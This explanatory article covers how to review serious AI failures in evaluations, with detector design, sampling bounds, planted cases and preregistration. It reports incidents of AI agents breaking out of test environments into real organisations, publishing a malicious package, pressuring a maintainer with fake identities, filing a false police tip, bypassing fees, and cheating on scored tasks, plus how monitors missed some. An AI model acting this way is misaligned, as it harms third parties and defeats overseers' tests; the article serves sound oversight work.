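# Blinded and Multi-Party Review of Serious Failures in AI Evaluations

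## What is reviewed, and what a review can decide

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Sometimes the system does something dangerous or forbidden during the test, such as breaking into a computer outside the test or trying to deceive a real person. Someone, often an employee of the company that built the system, then has to decide whether that happened, how serious it was and what should follow.

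Two safeguards can make such a decision easier to trust. *Blinding* means hiding facts from reviewers that could sway their label but are not evidence for it, such as which model the evaluators tested. In *multi-party review*, people from more than one organisation examine the evidence and can record their own conclusions. Clinical trials have long used blinded committees, but there are few direct measurements of how blinded review performs on severe AI failures.

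The problem became practical in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had searched its own records and found intrusions into three real organisations. In August, the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a case from the institute's own testing.

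### Runs, transcripts and high-consequence events

The systems in these cases were agents. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works in a loop, choosing each next step itself. A *run* is one attempt by an AI system at one test task, from start to finish. Evaluators usually repeat a task because the same system can behave differently each time. Dubois and colleagues gave agents 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge was attempted ten times, for a total of 400 runs.

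The *transcript* is the record of a run: the messages, the tool calls and their results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. It can be very long. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take thousands of actions in a single attempt. The paper also points out that a reader needs everything the agent received at the start, since nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without knowing the rules it had. This material is hard to reconstruct because the instructions may come partly from the test's designers, partly from the software around the model and partly from the company that supplies the model.

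Most evaluations reduce a run to pass or fail, which is too little information for reviewing serious failures. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a whole line of work in a software project). Both score zero. A pass can be just as uninformative, because an agent may reach the right answer by a method that no operator would accept.

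A *high-consequence event* is behaviour in an evaluation that caused serious harm, or that would count heavily in a decision to stop, restrict or release a system. A failed attempt can qualify under the second criterion. In the most serious case AISI reported, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it still treated the case as a serious incident.

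Events and runs are different units. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It added that these were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Anthropic counted three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. Comparing such totals requires knowing what each organisation counted.

Nobody can closely read 141,006 transcripts, so evaluators rely on a *detector*, an automated or human screen that picks out runs for closer review. It may be a simple keyword search or another language model told what to look for.

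### Four questions that need separate answers

Reviews of serious failures in AI evaluations tend to mix four questions: whether the failure occurred, how severe it was, why it happened, and what decision should follow. These questions require different evidence and can be answered at different times.

Reviewers need a definition of an event to decide whether one occurred. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a connection to an outside server was routine in its test. Anthropic's prompts had told the model that it had no internet access, so the same connection there was a sign that something had gone wrong. AISI counted as events actions beyond the scope of the test that were directed at real people and organisations. Without a stated boundary like this, two careful reviewers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether anything happened.

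Severity depends on what the scale measures. AISI assessed each event for its *potential* to cause real-world harm. Anthropic's most serious case involved actual loss. Across four runs, a model extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. A scale of actual harm would rank that case above anything in AISI's test, but one that gave most weight to the deception of real people could well reverse the order. Neither scale is wrong, but a reviewer has to know which one is in use.

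The cause of a failure is usually the last thing to become clear, and the judgment about it can change. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and in an alignment failure the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic had grounds for this view, since a misconfiguration had opened the internet connection. About a month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which also covered the AISI case, still blamed operational security but added two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

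One of the July runs fits the first of these descriptions. The model wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the setting was a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, but the package ran on 15 real systems.

The models' intrusions were the same in August as in July, but a reviewer who had lowered the severity label because of the July explanation would have had to relabel the events.

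People often have to decide what to do before they know what caused a failure. AISI terminated all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of its security alert, long before it could explain why the agents had acted as they did. Even at publication, it could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Its longer-term changes, such as monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, drew on the later analysis. A decision also involves tradeoffs and authority that no transcript contains, so two people may agree on every label and still disagree about whether to release the model.

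The same discipline applies to larger judgements than single events. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the level of risk and the position of the threshold are separate matters. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion that the risk was very low. That finding concerned the report's argument and left open whether the risk was actually low.

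### Adjudication and investigation

*Adjudication* means assigning a label to an event by applying a written rule to the evidence. Clinical event committees do this in medical trials when they decide whether a patient's episode counts as a heart attack. For AI, the equivalent rule is what Kirgis and colleagues call a rubric, a plain-language procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present in a transcript, and how strongly. Adjudication suits the first two questions. It works best for comparing many similar events, since everyone applies the same rule to them.

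*Investigation* means reconstructing what happened in one incident and why, without a fixed list of labels. Investigators follow leads, so they may need transcripts from before the incident, the configuration of the test machines and conversations with the people who set them up. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for this kind of investigation into its own incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, and the company would permit those employees to share confidential information.

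A panel of adjudicators does not need most of that material, and some of it would make their judgments worse. An engineer's explanation of why the model was not really at fault is useful to an investigator, but it distracts someone who must decide only whether a transcript meets the written definition of "severe". The panel's labels, however carefully assigned, do not explain what went wrong in the test environment.

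In an invented example of adjudicating many events, a developer tests an old and a new version of a model for 1,000 runs each. A detector flags 40 of the 2,000 runs. For simplicity, each flagged run contains at most one severe event. Two reviewers agree that 8 of the flagged runs contain a severe event and that 24 do not, and they disagree on the other 8. A third reviewer examines those 8 and confirms a severe event in 4. The total is 12 severe events, 3 from the old version and 9 from the new.

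### Blinding and independence

Blinding and independence are different properties, though people often speak of a "blinded, independent" review as if they were one. Blinding concerns what reviewers know, whereas independence concerns who they are and whom they depend on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes independence: evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions do not require evaluators to be blinded.

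A company can blind reviewers on its own staff. In the invented example, both reviewers could be employees of the developer who receive the flagged transcripts without any indication of which version produced them. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar within a research team. They suspected that a test of airline customer-service agents was marking good answers as wrong. They gave language models the prompt, the transcript, the agent's answer and the reference answer, but withheld the test's recorded result, and asked whether the answer deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each question by hand and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. These findings don't show how much the blinding changed the models' judgments.

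Outsiders can know nearly everything. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. People with this access will generally know which model they are looking at and what the company thinks of it, which is appropriate for an investigation.

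Blinding and multi-party review also guard against different errors. A reviewer who expects the new version to be safer may read an ambiguous transcript leniently, whoever employs them, and blinding addresses this bias. It doesn't help when a developer hands over only a selection of transcripts that suits it. An outside reviewer with the right to request the rest is more useful in that case, though that reviewer may already have firm opinions about the company.

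### Why the developer's own verdict may not suffice

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which the company that must judge whether a system is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position. Even when no one acts in bad faith, safety teams can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

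Self-review still has some value. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that internal teams know their systems deeply, and Anthropic's record in 2026 partly supports this. The company found intrusions that the two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed, published them and later gave a less flattering account of the cause. But its first search was incomplete. SecurityWeek reported that in August, while compiling material for an outside review by METR, the company found a batch of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

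The developer also controls the evidence. It holds the transcripts, and it usually chooses the reviewers and negotiates what they may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. The reviewers disclosed this in a *redaction statement*, a published note on whether the reviewed company removed material and whether the removal mattered. Anthropic removed nothing. NDTV reports that, under newer terms, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings and can only require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

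Redaction makes a review harder for outsiders to check. After METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended extensive redactions on commercial and safety grounds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they had this effect on METR's work.

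## Finding the events that need review

A review panel can judge only the runs it receives. In the invented example, reviewers saw 40 of 2,000 runs, so a severe event in any of the other 1,960 would not have been counted.

Reviewers spend some time on each harmless run that a detector flags, then reject it. No later step in the review will recover a severe event that the detector misses, because nobody reads the runs it doesn't flag. For serious failures, it therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, as far as reading time allows.

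The simplest way to find an event is for someone who works on the tests to report it. An engineer may see a machine contacting an unfamiliar address, or a researcher may come across something odd while reading transcripts for another purpose. People can notice problems that nobody has written a search for, but only if they are looking. Anthropic found that the seven runs behind its four intrusions each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and that the earliest dated from January. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the test environment, knew the environment was connected to the internet. Three of the four incidents weren't especially hard to find once someone looked. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified them by the next day.

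### Automated detectors

Even a crude search can find a lot. In an early study, *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges. Researchers read a sample of failed runs by hand and noticed that some models were refusing to do the work. They then used simple counts and keyword searches to find out how often this happened.

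One model, labelled B4, called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. About 30% of its transcripts had around 800 messages each, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The pass rate included these refusals as ordinary failures, so it was a poor measure of what B4 could do when it tried. A keyword search of transcripts from another model, B5, found a similar phrase in 10% and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

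Refusals are unusually easy to search for because a model tends to repeat the same stock phrase, but a model that breaks into the wrong company leaves no such phrase. The institute also read only failed runs by hand, which would not uncover a model that succeeded by forbidden means. The researchers acknowledged that a better protocol would include sampling that puts a statistical bound on how common a feature is.

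More elaborate detectors have a different problem in hacking tests, where permitted and forbidden actions can look the same. Anthropic ran several of its safeguards over the transcripts of its first three incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its released models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet. The company does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much.

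Another classifier, which screens individual actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked 66% of the actions in the malicious-package incident but only 7% of those in the incident involving an internal research model. Anthropic suggested that this was because the second transcript looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. The actions were unacceptable because of who owned the target. A detector can check ownership only if it has a list of permitted systems, and none of the prompts in these tests contained one.

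In August, Anthropic described a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company later found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the known incidents. That is encouraging, but the company built the monitors after it knew what the incidents looked like.

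### Models that read transcripts

A language model can look for behaviour that no specific phrase would reveal. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses language models to search for cheating, such as solving a task in a way its designers did not intend. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes CAISI's method.

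Each reviewer model receives the full transcript, the score from the original grading, information about the intended solution, and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and does not count, and includes an "other" category for methods nobody anticipated. The reviewer returns any categories that apply, each with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can go straight to them. Three different models review every transcript, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

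Averaging reduces the effect of one erratic model, but it can also hide a correct warning. If one model gives a confidence of 10 and the other two give 2, the average is about 4.7 and the transcript falls below the threshold. That may be acceptable for estimating how common cheating is. When screening for severe failures, it would be safer to send the panel any transcript that even one model rates highly and let people reject the false alarms.

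The amount of text a model reads at once also affects how reliably it scans. The UK AI Security Institute first had a language model scan whole transcripts, then found that scanning one message at a time was more reliable. However, scanning single messages can miss failures that are visible only across many messages. The institute spot-checked the scanner's positive and negative results, and noted that a proper statistical validation would have been better.

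A model can also read the decisive passage and fail to flag it. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the malicious-package incident. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the actions because it accepted the tested model's written claim to be in a simulation. When the researchers removed the tested model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%.

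Removing the reasoning from every transcript could cause monitors to miss some failures. In the internal research model incident, the same monitor would probably have found nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Together, the two results suggest screening each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and sending it to reviewers if either version is flagged. Using several reviewer models helps less if the same passage can mislead all of them.

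### How Anthropic's search widened

All of these methods depend on searching the right transcripts. Anthropic's July search covered only cybersecurity runs in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, and it missed a batch of runs. Anthropic then expanded the search from 141,006 runs to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many non-cyber evaluations and records from training. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The expanded search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

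This is much stronger evidence than the July search provided, but it falls short of a close reading of all 481 million transcripts. The first stage set aside about 98% of them, and the results for the rest depended on Claude's judgment.

In October, Anthropic published a set of less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders will find this harder to check because it withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

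A search for break-ins alone would be too narrow. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. In another, a model was supposed to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting one more confirmation page. In a third, during a company researcher's ordinary internal use, Claude discovered that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token and used one to query a database without paying the usual fee.

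### The false police tip and outside complaints

The October case that drew the most attention began on 18 July. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank.

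Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The tip had therefore gone unnoticed for 72 days, and the police learned of it after 81. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so notifying the police sooner after discovering it would have saved at most nine days.

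A detector could miss this event. The test was meant to use real websites, so internet access was not a warning sign, and there was no break-in. The model's instructions barred it from logging in or entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms, so a detector that looked only for broken instructions might have found nothing. A reviewer would need a definition that covers false statements to real people or institutions, whatever the prompt allowed. Anthropic said the model seemed to be creating example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this reading.

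The police could not have complained sooner, because the tip had gone to spam. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they found it in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. Complaints did not expose the intrusions disclosed in July either. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own search.

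For a complaint to reach the right company, someone must notice the harm, realise that an AI system caused it and work out whose system it was. An outside organisation that runs the test itself is much better placed to find failures. AISI, for example, could directly examine the transcripts from its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI found unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs.

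Complaints may become more useful if companies have to tell the people affected. US officials said on the day of Anthropic's October report that they were now requiring AI companies to do so, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. An affected organisation can then check its own records, as the Philadelphia police did, and correct the company's account if necessary, but the company still has to find the event first.

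### Reading a sample of the unflagged runs

None of these methods measures how many events it missed. The direct way to estimate this is to have people read a random sample of the runs that no method flagged.

Suppose that reviewers in the invented example read 200 of the 1,960 unflagged runs and find no severe event. Assume for now that readers miss nothing and that no run contains more than one severe event. Severe events could still be among the 1,760 runs that remain unread. If there are D of them in the whole pile, the chance that the sample contains none is:

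(1,760/1,960) × (1,759/1,959) × (1,758/1,958) × …, with D terms in all.

The first fraction is the chance that one particular severe run was left unread, the second is the chance that another was left unread too, and so on. With 27 severe runs, the product is about 5.4%, and with 28 it is about 4.8%. By the usual 95% standard, the sample rules out 28 or more severe runs but not 27.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When a random sample of n runs contains no events, the 95% upper bound on the underlying rate is about 3/n. Here 3/200 is 1.5%, and 1.5% of 1,960 is 29.4. This bound is slightly higher than the exact one because the rule doesn't account for the pile's finite size.

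The review had confirmed 12 severe events. If the detector had missed another 27, it would have found fewer than a third of the total. The comparison between versions could also be wrong, because the gap of six events would disappear if the detector had missed six more in the old version than in the new. It is therefore sensible to sample each version's unflagged runs separately.

Reviewers must read far more runs to get a tighter bound. To rule out three or more missed events, they need a sample large enough that, if there were three severe runs, it would leave out all three at most 5% of the time. If reviewers read a fraction f of the unflagged runs, the probability of leaving out any given severe run is 1 − f, and the probability of leaving out all three is about (1 − f)³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives 1 − f = 0.368, so f is about 0.63. The reviewers would have to read 63% of the unflagged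 runs, or 1,238 of them, without finding a severe event.

Both figures assume that readers recognise every severe event they read. If they recognise only 80%, the first bound rises from 27 to about 35 and the required share from 63% to 79%. If they recognise less than about 63%, even reading every run once would not rule out three missed events. A second independent reading would help, provided the two readers do not overlook the same events.

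The sample also has to be random. Reading the runs that came closest to triggering the detector may uncover more events and is often worth doing as well, but the bound does not apply to runs chosen that way. If a random sample of 200 contains one severe event, the best estimate is that the full set contains about ten.

In very large collections, sampling can reveal a detector that fails often but cannot rule out rare events. Anthropic's first-stage scan did not escalate about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing, the upper bound on the rate of missed events would be one in a thousand, so up to about 472,000 events could remain.

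### Planted cases

Another way to measure misses is to put known cases into the system and see whether it catches them. The LIGO collaboration, which looks for gravitational waves, did this in September 2010. A small group secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the signal of two merging objects, such as black holes. The other members knew that such a test, called a blind injection, might happen, but not when.

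Software picked out the signal within minutes. The collaboration then spent about six months analysing it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 its members met to learn whether the signal was real, and the organisers told them it was not. The exercise tested the instruments, the software and the scientists' judgment together, when everyone had reason to take the signal seriously. However, a single success could not show how often the process would work.

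An AI evaluator could do something similar with more cases. An organiser from outside the review would place transcripts of severe failures among the ordinary ones before the detector runs, and keep a sealed list of them. Suppose the organiser plants 20 cases, the detector flags 16, and the panel labels 14 of those as severe. The evaluator can then see that the whole process caught 70%, and that the detector missed four cases and the panel missed two. The organiser would have to remove the planted cases before anyone counted the real events, and be ready to step in before a planted case led someone to call the police or shut down a system.

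A perfect score on a small test still leaves considerable doubt about how many events a process misses. A process that catches only 86% of severe events has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 planted ones. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts passed a similar built-in test when it found all four known incidents again. But a search that catches only 47% of such events would also find all four about 5% of the time, and the company already knew how to recognise these incidents.

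Planted cases must also resemble the failures that matter. Transcripts of past incidents are realistic, but the detector's designers may have used the same incidents to build it. Invented transcripts can look artificial. Anthropic used a language model to write the supposedly human messages in its own simulations, and noted that they could read as though a model had written them. A reviewer who spots such a message may recognise the test, and a detector may score the transcript differently from a real one.

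A planted case tests only the steps that come after the point where it is added. Adding a false transcript to the runs in Anthropic's July search could have tested how well those transcripts were reviewed, but not whether a batch of transcripts was missing from the search. To test for that, the organiser would have to stage a failure on the evaluation machines and see whether its transcript reached the reviewers.

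## Fixing labels and decision rules before the results are seen

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different estimates of its *time horizon* from the same data. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

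The results differed because the model often cheated, and the estimate depended on how METR (2026) scored the runs in which it did. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

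| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three treatments can mislead. Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

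Under its usual practice, METR would have reported 11.3 hours, which Transformer puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Instead it published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

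The standing rule was useful because readers could see which figure METR would normally have reported. Without one, an evaluator could have picked the low figure to reassure people or the high figure to alarm them, and defended either. But the rule did not cover what to do when cheating made the estimate unreliable, and METR seems to have decided that after seeing the results. An evaluator could decide this in advance, for example by committing to publish no single estimate if more than a tenth of the runs involve cheating. This is especially valuable when the developer has a say in publication. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

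*Preregistration* means making a dated record of definitions, rules and the planned analysis before anyone sees the results. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of replications found statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies.

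Tests of AI systems are more prone to this problem, because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number seen earlier. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported that AI models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they do the reverse.

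### What a protocol has to settle

A review protocol starts by defining what qualifies as an event and which unit to count, so that nobody can choose between totals after seeing them. AISI counted 19 actions in 10 runs. It would have reported 10 events if it had counted runs, and perhaps only a few if it had counted incidents.

A severity scale needs borderline examples as well as obvious ones, and reviewers should test it before using it. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had language models grade 54 short answers, also written by language models, as successes, partial successes or failures. Reynolds had labelled 11 of the answers as partial successes, but none of the six combinations of judge and instructions identified more than two of these. The combination that agreed with Reynolds most often on this question never used the middle label. If reviewers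 treat a scale of minor, serious and severe in the same way, its middle level is useless, and a trial can reveal this before the real review.

The protocol should also fix how much evidence a label requires. Reynolds proposes recording what happened separately from the supposed cause, and grading the cause as demonstrated, strongly supported, consistent with the evidence or underdetermined by it. Reviewers can then record that a model sent a false statement without deciding whether it meant to deceive.

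Missing records also need a rule. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how the software around a model affects its scores on safety tests. Under his preregistered rules, he excluded 625 empty responses and counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as wrong. Those rules are reasonable for a multiple-choice test, but in a review of severe failures, a missing transcript could be the most important one. A cautious protocol would therefore report two totals, one counting missing runs as harmless and the other counting them as severe.

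It must also fix the number of reviewers and what happens when they disagree, since the voting rule can change the count.

Choosing the analysis in advance matters most when a result is borderline. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. They predicted that pressure, such as repeated criticism, would increase cheating. The p-value was 0.046, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but it rose to 0.093 after correcting for multiple hypotheses. They had registered this correction beforehand, so they reported that the data did not support the prediction.

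One drawback of keeping to the plan was that the registered analysis combined two kinds of pressure, so it could not show their separate effects. When Ozer and Nti separated them, they found that repeated failure and criticism had raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated, while a threat of shutdown had made no real difference. They reported this pattern as exploratory, which means that it should be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

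Registering a rule also does not fix its flaws. Ozer and Nti had registered a keyword search to find reports in which the agent disclosed the conflict between the test and the specification. The search found 95, but a later check by two language models found 259 that disclosed it at least partly. The search missed reports because many agents had described the conflict in bland terms such as "compatibility value". Researchers can avoid some of these failures by first testing the rule on old transcripts, and Vaccaro recommends that they disclose how many versions they tried.

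A protocol should tie each possible result to a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on thresholds for dangerous capabilities while designing a test, so that they don't have to argue about them during the test. The wording must also be precise, as the later dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold showed.

Finally, readers need to see how plans change. Gringras published a log of nine departures from his registered plan, some of which he later reversed. He also discovered that one set of questions, registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not measure it. Readers might never have learned of this mistake without the registration. He added a proper set in a dated addendum and kept the old one as a comparison.

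### A specimen protocol

For the invented comparison of an old and a new model version, a short protocol might read as follows.

1. **Event.** The model acts, or tries to act, against a real person, organisation or computer that is not on the test's written list of targets.
2. **Severity.** An event is severe if the model gains access without permission, exposes private data or deceives a real person, or makes a serious attempt to do so. Trying a stolen password that fails is severe. Loading a public webpage is minor.
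3. **Unit.** We count runs. A run with several severe events counts once.
4. **Evidence.** The tool calls or their results must show the action. The model's own claim to have done something is not enough.
5. **Missing records.** We label a run without a complete transcript "unknown" and give the totals with unknown runs counted first as harmless, then as severe.
6. **Search.** We fix the detector's settings before the first run. Reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs from each version.
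7. **Reviewers.** Two people label each run separately, without knowing the version. A third decides where they differ.
8. **Analysis.** We report severe runs per 1,000 for each version, and the difference with a 95% interval. Severe runs from the random sample appear separately.
9. **Decision.** We delay release if the main count contains at least five more severe runs for the new version than for the old. We stop testing at once if anyone outside suffers actual harm.
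10. **Amendments.** We log each change with its date, its reason and the names of those who had seen any results. Changes made after the first label do not alter the main count.

The reviewers in the example confirmed severe events in 3 runs of the old version and 9 of the new, so the gap of six would delay the release. The threshold of five is a judgment, and someone could reasonably have argued for four or eight. But if the developer had set the threshold after learning that the gap was six, an argument for eight would have been much harder to trust.

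### Proving that the rule came first

Public registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted store a protocol and record when the researchers submitted it. This is enough for most studies. But a protocol for severe failures may have to stay private for a while, because it can contain details of attacks or of the detector. If it were public, a developer might also train a model on its borderline examples, deliberately or by accident.

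A cryptographic commitment fixes the text without revealing it. The evaluator runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns it into a short string of characters called a digest. The evaluator publishes the digest immediately and the file later. Anyone can then recompute the digest from the file and check that it matches the published one. Changing even one comma would change the digest, and no known method can find a second file with the same digest. The file should also include a long random string, because outsiders who can guess most of a short protocol might otherwise try different thresholds until one produces the right digest.

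A digest doesn't show when it was made, so the evaluator needs an outside timestamp. Before randomly assigning its experimental conditions, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) used a signed timestamp under the RFC 3161 standard and OpenTimestamps, which anchors digests in the Bitcoin blockchain. The researchers later published the sealed file with three statements that were no longer true, including one that the study contained no results. Correcting them would have broken the file's match with its digest.

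*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) also used Bitcoin timestamps, but for three steps the relevant block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the researchers' own logs show that those plans came first. *LuthorSQL* (2026) offers weaker proof. Its registrations were private files with no outside timestamp, and the researchers first committed one of them to their records together with its results.

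A timestamp cannot show who had already looked at the data. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes a study whose researchers deposited their protocol with a third party and planned to withhold all results until sixty training runs had finished. But their software evaluated each run as it ended, and they inspected outcomes before correcting a figure and issuing their verdict. They disclosed this and reported no change to the scientific protocol, but the plan to withhold results had failed.

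An evaluator could also commit to ten different protocols and reveal only the one that gave the best result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a defence for audits of AI research agents, in which every audit started uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if it is never finished. A sealed deposit would also help. The developer would give the full protocol to an outside body, which could confirm that it was the only one, check that it was usable and release it on an agreed date even if the developer disliked the result.

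Fixing the method in advance is most convincing when nobody could have seen the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its full method on 25 March 2026 for models that did not yet exist, then applied it to six that came out later. A developer could do the same by registering its review protocol before training a new version of its model.

### Charters and blind analysis

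Clinical trials put most of these rules in a charter, which the organisers and the event committee agree on before reviews begin. A charter typically names the members, lists the documents they receive for each case, defines each type of event and sets out how to resolve disagreements. The definitions can be exact. For most heart attacks, reviewers need to see a change in the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with at least one value above a set limit. They also need other evidence, such as chest pain or changes on a heart tracing.

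AI evaluators can copy the charter's form more easily than its precision. A log can show that a model logged in to a server, but no equivalent record or test can show that it was deceptive. Evaluators therefore have to rely largely on borderline examples to define where a label applies, whereas a heart trial can use a troponin limit.

Physicists hide the answer from themselves while they decide how to analyse their data. In Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment, which measures the magnetism of particles called muons, two people outside the collaboration kept the exact frequency of a clock secret. The physicists needed that number to calculate their first result, and learned it in 2021 only after finishing their analysis. In searches for rare particle decays, physicists often hide the part of the data where a signal would appear and develop their selection rules on the rest.

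AI evaluators could adapt both methods. A colleague could replace the names of the model versions with random codes and reveal the names only after the team had fixed its exclusions and analysis. The team could also draft its severity scale using transcripts from older models before opening any from the new version. The second method transfers less well, because physicists usually know where in their data a signal should appear, but a new model may fail in ways no older one did.

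### What AI safety researchers have registered so far

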